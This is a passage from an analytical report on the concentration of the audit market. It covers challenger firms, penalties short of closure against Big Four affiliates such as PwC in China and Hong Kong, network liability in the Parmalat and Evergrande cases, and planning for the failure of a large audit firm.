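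No FTSE 350 company left a Big Four firm for a challenger in 2023 or 2024. The challengers' higher share in 2023 probably reflects earlier changes of auditor and companies that already had a challenger as auditor when they joined the index.

### Mergers and outside investment

Some challengers have tried to grow faster by joining with other firms or selling shares to investors. Mazars and the American firm FORVIS formed the Forvis Mazars network in 2024, and later that year the private equity firm Cinven agreed to buy a majority stake in Grant Thornton's British business. The FRC found in 2026 that investors were increasingly interested in audit firms but had completed relatively few deals in Britain.

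If two firms that each earned £29 million from public interest entities merged, a £42 million audit would equal 72 percent of their combined income from those entities, rather than 145 percent of either firm's. The merged firm could also share the cost of specialists, cover more countries and spread the risk of a lawsuit over more partners. But the merger would not add any auditors, and the staff of both firms would still be busy with their existing clients.

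Private equity could help more directly, because it could pay for recruits before any new client pays a fee. After a closure, that money might allow a challenger to hire whole teams from the failed firm. But investors often borrow to buy a business, and the FRC warns that this debt could make an audit firm less resilient. Outside ownership can also create conflicts of interest, since an audit firm may have to turn down companies in which its investor has a stake.

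Bloomberg Law linked outside investment to the challengers' recent gains in the FTSE 250. The Big Four were also shedding smaller clients in these years, so the investment may not have been the main cause. Hannes Verwey, a partner at PKF Littlejohn, told Crump that to grow in this market a firm needs better technology, methods and risk management as well as more auditors. The FRC has offered smaller firms lighter inspection in 2026 and 2027 if they invest in their quality controls. Lighter inspection frees staff to make improvements, but it also reduces scrutiny of firms whose audits have often been weaker.

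So far, challengers have added capacity mainly for medium-sized companies. Oxera's interviewees in 2006 thought that the Big Four would most likely lose a firm through a prosecution or lawsuit over misconduct, and that even then a mid-tier firm was unlikely to grow into a major rival. Oxera expected that regulators would instead have to make exceptions to the independence rules. If a Big Four firm failed today, a medium-sized company would have a better chance than in 2006 of finding a challenger to take over its audit, but a global bank would probably still need one of the three remaining firms, or a challenger that had hired most of the bank's old audit team in every country where the bank does substantial business.

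## Penalties that stop short of closing a firm

If a Big Four firm's largest clients might not find another auditor, regulators have a reason to choose a penalty that lets the firm finish its existing audits. Since 2004 they have used fines, bans on new clients and temporary suspensions against EY or PwC firms in the United States, Japan, India, Germany, mainland China and Hong Kong. Most of the firms survived, but ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, closed about a year after a two-month suspension.

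### What each penalty means for existing clients

Hong Kong's regulator, the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council (AFRC), has much the same range of penalties as Britain's FRC. The AFRC's *Discipline Policy Statement for PIE Auditors and Registered Responsible Persons* lists penalties from a private reprimand to the loss of a firm's registration.

| Penalty | What an existing client must do |
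|---|---|
| Reprimand or fine | Nothing |
| Monitor or compulsory reforms | Nothing |
| Ban on new clients | Usually nothing; it can reappoint the firm |
| Suspension | Find another auditor if it needs a signed report before the suspension ends |
| Permanent ban or loss of registration | Find another auditor |

A fine affects clients only if it is large enough to threaten the firm. Under its *Audit Enforcement Procedure Sanctions Policy* (2026), the FRC usually considers the revenue of the firm or business unit involved, and it can raise a fine that seems too small to deter. Hong Kong, unlike Britain, caps the fine for each act of misconduct. The AFRC gives the cap as HK$10 million or three times the profit or loss involved, whichever is higher.

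A monitor, such as the one KPMG accepted in 2005, checks whether the firm carries out its promised reforms while its audits continue.

The effect of a client ban depends on its wording. In 2019 Malaysia's Audit Oversight Board barred a small firm, Afrizan Tarmili Khairul Azhar, from accepting or auditing public interest entities for 12 months, according to The Star's *SC AOB fines and bars audit firm, auditors for 12 months* (2019). Because the ban covered audits as well as new appointments, it worked like a suspension.

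The effect of a suspension depends on when it falls. A company that must publish audited accounts in April might not notice if its auditor were suspended the previous July and August, but a suspension in March and April could make it miss the deadline.

### The main cases

| Firm | Misconduct | Penalty | Clients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, United States, 2004 | Business ties with an audit client, PeopleSoft | Six months without new public audit clients; repayment of about $1.7 million in fees | Existing clients could stay | Survived |
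| ChuoAoyama, Japan, 2006 | Accountants helped Kanebo falsify its accounts | Two-month suspension | About a quarter left | Dissolved in 2007 |
| Price Waterhouse, India, 2018 | Failed audits of Satyam | Two-year ban on auditing listed companies | Ban covered existing clients after a transition | Ban set aside in 2019; survived |
| EY, Germany, 2023 | Failed audits of Wirecard | €500,000 fine; two years without new public interest clients | Some left before the penalty | Survived |
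| PwC Zhong Tian, mainland China, 2024 | Concealed fraud at Evergrande's main subsidiary | 441 million yuan fine; six-month suspension | Mainland-listed clients fell from 107 to under 30 | Survived, but smaller |
| PwC Hong Kong, 2026 | Misconduct in Evergrande audits | HK$300 million fine; six months without new listed clients; HK$1 billion for investors | More than 20 large clients left in 2025 | Survived |
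| BF Borgers, United States, 2024 | Sham audits | $12 million fine; permanent SEC bar | All SEC-registered clients had to leave | Shut out of the market |

### Bans on new clients in the United States and Germany

EY developed and marketed software with PeopleSoft while auditing it. In April 2004 an SEC administrative law judge ruled that this violated the independence rules, and barred EY from accepting new public companies as audit clients for six months.

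EY probably missed out on only a few large clients because of the ban. By GAO's count, an average of only about 11 Fortune 1000 companies changed auditors in a six-month period in those years. If EY would otherwise have won a quarter of them, it missed out on about three.

EY's German firm had approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company, for about a decade. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion it had reported as cash turned out to be missing. In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, said it had fined the firm €500,000 and banned it from taking on new public interest clients for two years. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. Commerzbank had already decided to replace EY, while Deutsche Bank kept it.

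A ban on new clients protects the punished firm's existing clients but leaves other companies with fewer choices. During Germany's ban on EY, a German company that had to replace KPMG under the EU's rotation rules could choose only Deloitte or PwC if it wanted a Big Four auditor, and independence rules might have excluded one of those.

### The ban that an Indian tribunal set aside

Satyam was an Indian technology company whose chairman confessed in 2009 to years of false accounting. Its auditors were Price Waterhouse firms, PwC's affiliates in India. In 2011 the SEC and the PCAOB fined five of these firms a total of $7.5 million, and the firms agreed not to accept new American clients for six months.

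India's securities regulator, SEBI, imposed a much harsher penalty in January 2018. It barred firms in the Price Waterhouse network from auditing listed Indian companies for two years, although they could finish their work for the financial year under way. After that, even listed clients that wanted to stay would have had to leave.

An appeals tribunal set the ban aside in September 2019, more than ten years after the chairman's confession. It held that SEBI had no authority to discipline auditors for poor work and had not proved that the firms took part in the fraud. A threat of suspension is weak if partners expect a long delay and think the regulator may lack the power to carry it out.

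### ChuoAoyama's two-month suspension

ChuoAoyama was one of Japan's four largest audit firms. After some of its accountants helped Kanebo, a cosmetics company, falsify its accounts, the Financial Services Agency suspended most of the firm's legally required audits for July and August 2006. Most large Japanese companies end their financial year in March, so they had already finished their annual audits by July.

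*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) examined how ChuoAoyama's clients responded to its suspension. About a quarter of them left, and larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to go. Lawsuits against auditors were rare in Japan, so clients had little reason to worry about whether the firm could pay damages. Skinner and Srinivasan concluded that the companies more likely to leave valued an auditor's reputation for good work. Leaving was also easier because PwC had set up a second Japanese firm, Aarata, which hired many of ChuoAoyama's staff.

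ChuoAoyama resumed work in September under the name Misuzu, with most of its clients. That winter, regulators found that Nikko Cordial, a securities company the firm audited, had inflated its profits. In February 2007 Misuzu announced that it would transfer its staff and clients to other firms, and it dissolved in July.

The suspension weakened the firm, but it might have survived without the second scandal. After the firm closed, PwC remained in Japan through Aarata.

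### PwC Zhong Tian since 2024

PwC Zhong Tian is PwC's audit firm in mainland China. It audited Hengda, the main subsidiary of Evergrande, a property developer that defaulted in 2021. Zhu and Xie report in *China hits PwC with six month ban and large fine* that the Chinese securities regulator found 88 percent of the firm's records of visits to building sites to be unreliable. The regulator also found that some homes the auditors had considered ready for buyers were still vacant land, and that the auditors had excluded from their samples any properties Evergrande marked as off limits.

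In September 2024 the securities regulator fined the firm 325 million yuan. The finance ministry fined it another 116 million yuan, closed its Guangzhou branch and suspended its business for six months. During the suspension, the firm could not sign documents such as annual results and applications to list shares in mainland China. The suspension ended in March 2025, before the April deadline for mainland companies' annual reports, so clients that wanted to keep the firm could wait.

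Many clients had left the firm before the penalty. The Irish Times (2024) reported in July that the firm had lost at least 561 million of the 869 million yuan that mainland-listed companies had paid it for audits in 2023, or about 65 percent. China Life Insurance alone had paid 65 million yuan. The lost fees were larger than the later fine, and the firm would lose them every year, although not all of that money was profit.

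By September, more than 50 Chinese companies had dropped PwC or cancelled plans to hire it. The firm had about 400 Chinese clients in March, including those listed abroad, according to Zhu and Xie (2024). According to the summary of Caixin's *PwC's Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026), PwC's mainland-listed clients fell from 107 to fewer than 30, and its Chinese workforce fell from more than 20,000 to about 13,000.

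Revenue fell much less than the number of mainland-listed clients:

| Revenue | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.9 billion yuan | 6.3 billion yuan | −20% |
| Audits | 6.8 billion yuan | 5.8 billion yuan | −15% |

Accounting Today's *PwC troubles in China deepen* reports the 2024 total, which was about 11 percent lower than in 2023. Mainland-listed companies had provided only a small part of the firm's income, and it kept many clients that were private or listed elsewhere. The 2024 figures may understate the damage because they cover less than four months of the suspension. About 77 mainland partners left between December 2024 and June 2025, when 220 remained.

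The suspension also affected the firm for longer than six months. Chinese regulators had told state-owned and mainland-listed companies to be "extremely cautious" about auditors penalised in the previous three years. Zhu and Xie reported that the suspension would keep the firm from winning new clients of either kind for three years. According to Caixin's summary, the firm cannot work for state-owned companies until about March 2028.

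PwC Zhong Tian seems to have kept some existing clients despite that restriction. It audited the 2025 accounts of the carmaker SAIC and of Shanghai International Port, both controlled by Shanghai's city government, according to CICPA's official list of audits, *上市公司 2025 年度财务报表审计报告情况明细表* (2026).

Chinese regulators could punish PwC this severely partly because mainland companies had many other auditors to choose from. The Big Four audited only 7 percent of mainland-listed companies, though they collected 32 percent of the audit fees. Large local firms, including affiliates of BDO and RSM, hired PwC's former staff and took over some of its clients. The authorities had already suspended Deloitte's Beijing branch for three months in 2023 and fined it 211.9 million yuan over its audits of China Huarong Asset Management.

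### Hong Kong's ban on new listed clients

PwC's Hong Kong firm, which is legally separate from PwC Zhong Tian, signed the audit reports for the whole Evergrande group. In April 2026 the AFRC (2026) found that the auditors had ignored evidence from their own site visits that homes were unfinished, and had let managers substitute other properties for those chosen for inspection. The Hong Kong firm had also relied heavily on the mainland office without properly checking its quality controls.

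The AFRC fined the firm HK$300 million, barred it from working for new listed clients for six months, and fined two former partners HK$5 million each. On the same day, PwC agreed with another regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), to set aside HK$1 billion to compensate Evergrande's minority shareholders. According to Insurance Journal, PwC did not admit liability in that agreement. Evergrande's liquidators, who are also suing PwC, have asked a court to cancel it, according to Accounting Today's *Evergrande liquidators seek to quash regulator's PwC HK deal* (2026).

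The fine was far larger than earlier ones in Hong Kong. The AFRC's *2025-26 Annual Enforcement Report* (2026) reports total fines of HK$11.7 million for the year to March 2026. In October 2025, the AFRC fined PwC only HK$800,000 over another client's accounts, according to its list of cases. Before the Evergrande decision, Wong (2024), in *Beijing slapped PwC China with a multi-million dollar fine*, reported that the regulator could fine PwC up to HK$10 million. But that limit applies to each act of misconduct, and the regulator can instead fine up to three times the profit from the act if that is more. It could therefore impose a HK$300 million fine for 30 acts at HK$10 million each, or for one act that earned HK$100 million.

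A note to the AFRC's announcement says existing clients may reappoint PwC. The ban also does not apply to an existing private client that lists its shares in Hong Kong during the six months. The AFRC called the fine and the ban "necessary and appropriate" because the failures were serious, and it gave PwC credit for its reforms. But neither the announcement nor the annual enforcement report explains why the AFRC exempted existing clients.

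A shortage of other auditors is a plausible reason for stopping short of a full suspension. PwC Hong Kong audits nearly 300 companies listed in the city, and its clients make up the largest share of the Hang Seng Index by market value. Two months before the decision, the AFRC (2026) had warned that several audit firms had taken on so many new share listings that they might lack the capacity to do good work. A full suspension could have sent nearly 300 more companies to these firms.

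The AFRC did not make this connection, however, and may have had other reasons. The mainland authorities had already suspended PwC Zhong Tian over the same scandal, and PwC Hong Kong (2026) said the audits in question had taken place on the mainland. The AFRC had also never restricted the work of a listed-company auditor, so it may have preferred to start with a milder ban.

Most of PwC's known client losses in Hong Kong came before the ban. According to Caixin's summary, more than 20 large clients, including the insurer AIA and the sportswear company Li Ning, left in May and June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *PwC Loses Hong Kong Exchange Audit to KPMG in Evergrande Fallout* (2026) reports that six days after the penalty, shareholders of the city's stock exchange approved a move to KPMG, but the exchange had announced its choice the previous November.

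The penalties were expensive for PwC's partners. The fine and compensation total HK$1.3 billion, an average of HK$5.2 million for each of the 250 partners the Hong Kong firm had at the end of 2024. Insurance does not usually cover regulatory fines, and the partners have unlimited liability. *PwC Hong Kong partners to miss payouts after Evergrande-linked sanction* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the firm kept money from the earlier sale of a business instead of paying it to partners.

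In *China Evergrande's Liquidation Prompts Some PwC Partners to Weigh Shielding Assets*, Luo, Liu and Wong (2026) interviewed partners who feared they might have to contribute more. One had considered divorce to protect his wealth.

### How the SEC shut out BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a small Colorado firm with a very large number of small clients. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. The firm had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work, and it had invented records of planning meetings. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients made filings that used its work, and at least 75 percent of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke PCAOB standards.

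BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million. The SEC permanently barred both from practising before it, with immediate effect. Clients could no longer use the firm's audit reports in new filings, even for years it had already audited.

Many clients had to file quarterly reports by mid-May, and a new auditor had to review the figures first. SEC staff told them they could use the ordinary procedure for late filings, which gives a company five extra days for a quarterly report and 15 for an annual one. The SEC had given Andersen's clients 60 days.

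Each client had to find a new auditor. Trump Media & Technology Group, the best-known client, hired Semple, Marchal & Cooper, a small Arizona firm, within days. The new auditor also had to re-audit any earlier year included in the client's next annual report, so a company that needed two years of accounts might have to pay for a second audit of a year it had already paid BF Borgers to audit. Companies with little money or poor records would have had more trouble finding a firm to do this.

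BF Borgers' 369 clients outnumbered PwC Hong Kong's listed clients, but could find new auditors much more easily. Most were small enough for a small firm to audit, and GAO had found hundreds of small firms with public clients. The SEC could therefore remove BF Borgers without leaving large companies short of auditors, although clients that may not have known about the fraud had to pay for the switch.

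### Why some penalties are fatal

A firm's survival depends less on the length of a penalty than on whether existing clients can legally stay and still meet their filing deadlines. ChuoAoyama closed after a two-month suspension, while EY's German firm survived a two-year ban on new clients. EY's existing clients in Germany could stay and file on time, and PwC Zhong Tian's could if they waited until March. BF Borgers' clients had to leave, and Andersen's had good reason to fear that they would soon have to as well.

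The firm also needs clients and staff to believe that no further penalties will follow. PwC Hong Kong told clients that its settlement concluded the regulators' Evergrande cases. ChuoAoyama might have recovered from the Kanebo scandal, but after Nikko Cordial its clients had reason to expect more trouble. Partners may also follow departing clients to another firm.

Concentration can weaken partial penalties as well as make closing a firm harder. Clients can leave more easily when they have many other auditors to choose from, so a mild penalty can do a firm serious damage. Mainland Chinese companies had many alternatives, and PwC Zhong Tian lost most of its mainland-listed clients. Large companies that depend on the Big Four have fewer, so more of them may stay with an auditor they no longer trust.

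China is an imperfect test of this idea because the government also influenced the choices of state-owned companies. EY's client losses in Germany and the United States may have been smaller because regulators there did not suspend the firm.

### Whether a ban on new clients deters

A ban on new clients costs a firm only the work it would have won. Suppose a firm normally wins 20 new clients a year and earns a total profit of $2 million from each before the client leaves. A six-month ban would cost it ten clients, or $20 million. If partners think they have a 25 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost is $5 million, so an offence that earns them more than $5 million could still be worthwhile.

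The scandal itself may cost more. If it drives away 30 existing clients, the firm loses another $60 million, and the expected cost of the offence rises to $20 million. If only five leave, because the others have no suitable auditor to switch to, the expected cost is $7.5 million.

The ban's dates can change these figures. Hong Kong companies often appoint auditors at annual meetings in May and June, so PwC's ban from April to October covered the busiest part of the year for appointments. The firm could have missed close to a full year's new appointments, except where companies postponed a change of auditor until the ban ended. With a ban from July to December, it might have missed very few.

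Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, said the HK$1 billion settlement would send "an unequivocal message to the audit profession", according to China Daily (2026). The settlement is probably a stronger deterrent than the ban, because partners can see what it will cost them. But it is less precisely targeted, since partners who never worked on Evergrande may have to pay while some of those responsible have already left.

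Larger fines can also deter misconduct without forcing clients to change auditors. Golden writes in *Rankings report* that a revised Chinese law will raise the maximum fine for a false audit report from five to ten times the illegal gain from January 2027. If the authorities always imposed the maximum, a 10 percent chance of being caught would be enough to make an offence unprofitable, down from 20 percent. Where Hong Kong's limit of three times the profit applies, the figure is 33 percent. These calculations assume that regulators can identify the whole gain, including the fees a firm earns over many years by keeping a client happy, and that the firm can pay the fine without closing.

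## Whether punishment in one country spreads through a global network

China suspended PwC Zhong Tian in 2024, and PwC's firms in other countries kept auditing. But when American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen in 2002, its foreign firms joined rival networks within months, although nobody had charged them. A regulator considering closing a Big Four firm therefore needs to know whether the damage would spread abroad. It could spread if courts made other parts of the network pay, if clients abroad lost trust in the name, or if multinational companies lost their auditor in a country where they need one.

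### How a network is built

Each of the Big Four is a network of legally separate firms. Local partners generally own the member firm in each country, which follows that country's licensing and auditing rules. A coordinating entity manages the brand and sets common standards, but usually serves no clients. PwC's is PwC International, a British company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Deloitte's was for many years a Swiss *verein*, or association, headquartered in New York.

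Separately owned firms can still be under a great deal of common control. Judge Kaplan (2009), in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation*, described the rules that bound Deloitte's member firms. The firms had to use the coordinating entity's audit methods and software, let it review their work every three years, buy specified amounts of insurance and accept clients referred by other member firms. They could not sue one another. Most had no lawyers of their own and relied on the coordinating entity's.

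For an international client, one partner directs auditors from several member firms. In the Evergrande audits, for example, PwC's Hong Kong firm relied on a mainland office. The AFRC found that Evergrande provided more than 80 percent of the revenue of the partner in charge, despite common standards. The partner therefore had a strong reason to keep the client happy.

### Parmalat and the tests of control

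Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003 after it admitted that a bank account supposedly holding $4.9 billion did not exist. Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited the company until 1999, when Italian law forced a change and Deloitte's Italian firm took over. Grant Thornton kept the audit of a Caribbean subsidiary, and investors who later sued alleged that Parmalat had moved the fraud there to hide it from Deloitte.

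The investors sued the Italian firms in New York, along with the networks' American firms and the two coordinating entities, Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu and Grant Thornton International. The case came before Kaplan, who had dismissed most of the charges against KPMG's former staff in the tax shelter case. He applied two tests to decide whether a jury could reasonably hold the coordinating entities responsible for what the Italian auditors did.

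The agency test comes from common law. An employer, or "principal", is liable for wrongs that its agent commits in the course of the work, even if the principal knew nothing about them. Under New York law, an agency relationship exists if the agent has agreed to act for the principal and the principal keeps some control over the agent.

The other test comes from section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act. Anyone with the power to direct a wrongdoer's management and policies shares its liability, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Kaplan held that having the power was enough, even if the coordinating entity had not used it. He acknowledged that other judges also required some culpable part in the wrongdoing.

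Courts in New York had earlier dismissed claims against the coordinating entities of KPMG and PwC because setting standards and checking that member firms followed them did not amount to controlling a particular audit. But Deloitte's coordinating entity had also intervened in the Parmalat audit. In 2002 Deloitte's Brazilian and Italian firms disagreed about whether the Brazilian audit report should draw attention to some of Parmalat's dealings with related parties. The Italian firm asked the coordinating entity to "arbitrate". The entity's chief executive, James Copeland, appointed a colleague, who told both firms that leaving the dealings out was unacceptable.

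Deloitte said the colleague had only helped the two firms reach a voluntary agreement. Kaplan thought a jury could either believe that or conclude that the coordinating entity had dictated the result, so he refused to dismiss the claim. Deloitte replied that its coordinating entity had "provided no services of any kind" to Parmalat, according to CFO's *Judge OK to Sue Deloitte over Parmalat* (2009).

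The evidence against Grant Thornton International mostly concerned its general powers. Kaplan's ruling on Grant Thornton in *In Re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (2009) applied Illinois law, under which the test is whether the principal had the right to control how the agent did its work. An audit manual gave member firms nearly 200 pages of detailed procedures. Grant Thornton International could also discipline them. It had stripped its firm in El Salvador of the Grant Thornton name, and after Parmalat's collapse it threatened to expel the Italian firm unless the managing partner gave up that post. Under the membership agreement, no member firm could act for the network, but Kaplan held that such a clause did not settle the matter for outsiders who had not signed it.

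Kaplan also let the claims against the American firms go ahead, which could have made one member firm liable for another's work. Grant Thornton International had no offices or employees of its own and worked from the American firm's premises in Chicago and the British firm's in London. The American firm was its largest funder and could veto new members. At Deloitte, Copeland ran the American firm and the coordinating entity at the same time. If the American firm controlled the coordinating entity, and the coordinating entity controlled the Italian firm, American partners could have to pay damages over an Italian audit. Deloitte's American firm objected that no single piece of evidence proved control, but Kaplan answered that the evidence had to be considered together.

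No jury decided the question because the defendants settled with Parmalat's investors. In November 2009 Deloitte's coordinating entity agreed to pay $8.5 million and Grant Thornton's $6.5 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Parmalat Auditors Settle U.S. Investor Lawsuit for $15 Million* (2009). The investors' lawyer, James Sabella, said it was "very rare" for such entities to settle at all. The $15 million was about 11 percent of the $138.2 million the investors believed they had lost, though Sabella said earlier settlements might have reduced their claims, according to Going Concern's *Deloitte, Grant Thornton Settle with Parmalat Investors*. Two Italian Deloitte firms had agreed to pay $149 million in related litigation in 2007, according to Manifest's *Parmalat auditors settle with investors*, far more than Deloitte's coordinating entity agreed to pay.

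### The Banco Espirito Santo case against BDO

The Portuguese bank Banco Espirito Santo had invested in a Miami finance company that turned out to be a fraud. BDO's American firm had audited the company, and in 2007 a Florida jury ordered the firm to pay about $521 million. The bank also wanted to hold BDO International, the network's coordinating entity, liable.

A Florida appeals court ruled in 2008 that a jury should decide whether the American firm was BDO International's agent. By Kaplan's summary, the evidence included BDO International's power to make member firms serve clients, follow its directives and submit to reviews. The Florida court was therefore more willing than the earlier New York courts to treat a network's ordinary rules as possible evidence of control. A jury reportedly later cleared BDO International, and in 2010 an appeals court overturned the $521 million verdict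 against the American firm and ordered a new trial.

The legal separation of member firms has therefore protected coordinating entities fairly well. Claimants have sometimes defeated early attempts to dismiss their cases, but in these two disputes the coordinating entities paid only modest settlements.

### The Evergrande claim against PwC International

Evergrande's liquidators are making a much larger claim. They sued PwC's Hong Kong and mainland firms in March 2024 and later added PwC International as a defendant, according to Insurance Journal's *Evergrande Liquidators Seek $8.4 Billion From PwC International in Hong Kong Court* (2026). They allege that negligent audits for 2017 to 2020 led Evergrande to pay 42.4 billion yuan in dividends it should not have paid.

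The claim against the two local firms is for 57.9 billion yuan, or about $8.5 billion, according to the judgment as reported by 李 (2026) in *香港高院驳回普华永道国际剔除诉讼申请，需继续应诉恒大清盘人巨额索赔*. The liquidators want PwC International to share responsibility for 38.1 billion yuan of that sum. The claim against it is smaller because the time limit for suing it over the 2017 audit had run out.

The claim is about 50 times the HK$1.3 billion that PwC Hong Kong agreed to pay in fines and compensation. The two local firms had about 470 partners between them at the latest counts, so the full sum would be roughly 123 million yuan ($18 million) per partner. Even a partial award could exceed what the firms can pay, which gives the liquidators a good reason to look for another defendant. *The first shot across the bow* (Risby, Kwok and Wong, 2026) describes a global trend of claimants suing coordinating entities to reach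 the rest of a network and its insurance.

Evergrande's liquidators argue that PwC International was itself careless in monitoring the audits, whereas the Parmalat investors wanted the coordinating entities held liable for the Italian firms' wrongdoing. The liquidators allege that PwC International could place a member firm under "supervised remediation" and replace its leaders, that people it organised spent a total of 159 days reviewing Evergrande audits, and that it publicly admitted the mainland firm's work had fallen below the network's standards.

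PwC International replied that it had no contract or contact with Evergrande, received no fee for the audits and was not qualified to do audits in Hong Kong. It also relied on engagement letters in which Evergrande had agreed not to sue other PwC entities. Risby and colleagues consider that agreement one of its strongest arguments, although such clauses are enforceable under Hong Kong law only if they are reasonable.

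On 26 August 2026 Deputy High Court Judge Patrick Fung refused to dismiss the claim. He had to assume that the liquidators' allegations were true and could dismiss the claim only if it was almost certain to fail. He held that a duty of care was arguable under either of two tests, which Yip and Cheung (2026) set out in *DCC Commercial Digest*. The first is whether the harm was foreseeable, the parties were closely enough connected and a duty would be fair. The second is whether PwC International had assumed responsibility for the audits.

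Fung called PwC International's evidence "inadequate and unsatisfactory", according to *PwC International Can't Exit Evergrande Case, HK Court Rules* (Liu and Luo, 2026). He left the engagement letters and the question of liability for trial. PwC International said it disagreed with the decision and was considering its legal options.

Even a victory at trial would not automatically make PwC's partners in London or New York pay. A coordinating entity that earns no audit fees depends on its member firms for money, as Grant Thornton International did. If PwC International could not pay, the member firms would probably have to choose between contributing to save it and setting up a replacement. A trial threatens the member firms because it could force that choice on them and make internal documents public.

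### How far a bad reputation travels

Networks encourage clients to think of them as a single firm. Grant Thornton International told its member firms to stop using the words "member firm" and "network" in their promotional material, partly because the words "drew attention to the structure". Clients who see a network as one worldwide firm when they hire it may still see it that way after a scandal in one country.

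Share prices give some evidence of how investors judge an auditor's other clients. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that Andersen's other American clients lost value in the three days after the firm admitted shredding Enron documents, and that clients of its Houston office lost more. Investors seem to have trusted the whole firm less but blamed the office closest to the scandal most. *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) disputed this. Andersen had many clients in the energy industry, whose shares were falling for other reasons, and the paper argued that such effects could explain the losses.

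Both studies concern offices of one American partnership. A separately owned firm in another country is more distant than an office in another state, so its clients would probably react less. This is consistent with what happened in Japan, where companies lost more confidence in ChuoAoyama than in PwC, and PwC kept its place in the market through Aarata after ChuoAoyama's suspension.

### Why Andersen's foreign firms left

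Andersen's foreign firms had the same kind of legal separation, but their network still broke up. The American firm earned about $4 billion of the network's roughly $9 billion in annual revenue. Andersen's foreign firms audited the local subsidiaries of its American clients. When one of those clients moved to Deloitte, for example, Deloitte's foreign firms could take over the subsidiaries' audits. An Andersen practice in Madrid could therefore lose work even if Spanish companies still trusted it.

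Staying in Andersen's network also became riskier as other firms left. A network with firms in 80 countries is much less useful to a multinational client once 20 of them have gone, and partners who waited could expect worse terms from the remaining bidders. KPMG discussed taking in Andersen's firms outside the United States as a group, but the talks failed in the spring of 2002 and the firms made separate deals in each country. The practices in Hong Kong and mainland China joined PwC, most of the British practice went to Deloitte, and Ernst & Young signed up more than half of the total.

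The foreign firms also had reason to leave because they feared Enron claims and a damaged reputation, and the order of events does not show which reason mattered most. But their departure did not depend on a court holding them liable. The loss of the American firm, with its clients and money, was probably enough on its own to make the network hard to sustain.

### When a multinational loses one of its auditors

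A British company might earn 60 percent of its revenue in Britain, 30 percent in the United States and 10 percent in Italy, and use auditors from one network in all three countries. If the Italian firm closes, the company keeps its lead auditor, the British firm, which can usually hire another network's Italian firm but must instruct that firm and check its work. If the British firm closes, the company needs a new lead auditor, which will probably want to use its own network in the United States and Italy. The old network's American and Italian firms would then lose the client too, even though they did nothing wrong.

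The effect on the network therefore depends largely on where the punished firm is. A regulator in a country with few multinational headquarters can probably close a member firm without destroying the network, provided that local companies can find other auditors. Grant Thornton International ended its Italian firm's membership after Parmalat, and the network survived. The American and British authorities cannot count on this, because so many large groups have their lead auditors in those two countries. A network can limit the damage by setting up a replacement firm, as PwC did in Japan, if the regulator will license it and there are enough untainted partners to run it.

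### Who pays for a failure under a shared name

Punishment is more practical because the Big Four networks are made up of separate member firms. If each of the Big Four were a single worldwide partnership, a suspension in China could threaten audits in Chicago, and Chinese regulators might hesitate to act or face pressure from other governments. Partners in Chicago could also fairly object to being punished for audits they took no part in.

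But separation weakens the incentive to stop a bad audit. Suppose a multinational pays a network $50 million a year, including $5 million to the member firm in one country. Auditors there discover that the company has invented sales. If they refuse to sign, the network could lose all $50 million. If they sign and a regulator later fines their firm $20 million, the firms that shared the other $45 million pay nothing unless they also lose clients over the scandal. Leniency therefore benefits the network as a whole, even though it would not benefit the local firm on its own.

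Holding coordinating entities liable would correct some of this, but it could discourage them from supervising their member firms. Investors used Deloitte's reviews and its settlement of an internal dispute as evidence of control, and Evergrande's liquidators are relying on PwC International's 159 days of reviews. Risby and colleagues point out that the arrangements that improve audits also help claimants. A coordinating entity might decide it is safer to protect the brand and review fewer audits.

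The good-faith defence in American securities law offers a way round this problem. A controlling entity can escape liability if it has "maintained and enforced" a reasonable system of supervision. In the Deloitte case, Kaplan did not accept written policies as sufficient proof, because Deloitte had not shown how it applied them in practice. Under a rule like that, a network would do better in court by supervising its member firms properly than by leaving them alone. The rule would also give partners in other member firms a financial reason to deal with a careless firm before a regulator has to consider closing it.

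## Planning for the failure of a large audit firm

Planning could make it cheaper to close a large audit firm, which would make the threat of closure more believable. For example, if planning cut the cost of a closure from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, closing a guilty firm would be worthwhile if it brought the public a benefit of $2 billion. A resolution plan sets out how to move or preserve a failing firm's clients, staff and work. Large banks have had to write such plans since the 2008 financial crisis, but audit firms fail differently.

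### Why a bank-style rescue fits badly

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can close it on a Friday and have another bank reopen its branches on Monday. Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to panic, and the bank's loans keep their value because borrowers still owe the money. A very large bank has also issued bonds, which the authorities can turn into shares to absorb its losses.

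An audit firm has little capital beyond what its partners have paid in, and no large group of bondholders. Its main assets are its staff, clients and reputation. The lawyer James Doty, who later chaired the PCAOB, told the US Treasury's Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession that "with any anticipation of bankruptcy, these mobile assets are gone". He said the profession firmly believed that no accounting firm had ever come out of bankruptcy and continued to practise.

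Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American audit firm, filed for bankruptcy in 1990. A $73 million court judgment contributed to the bankruptcy, according to research that Cunningham cites, and bad publicity made it almost impossible for the firm to win new clients.

Government money would therefore help an audit firm less than it helps a bank. Cunningham cites the earlier rescues of the carmaker Chrysler and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which both needed financing. Money could pay an audit firm's legal bills, but it could not restore a lost licence or make investors trust the firm's audit reports.

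### How a failure would unfold

Suppose one of the Big Four announces in November that it will stop auditing listed companies at the end of the year. Most of its clients have December year-ends and must publish audited accounts by about March.

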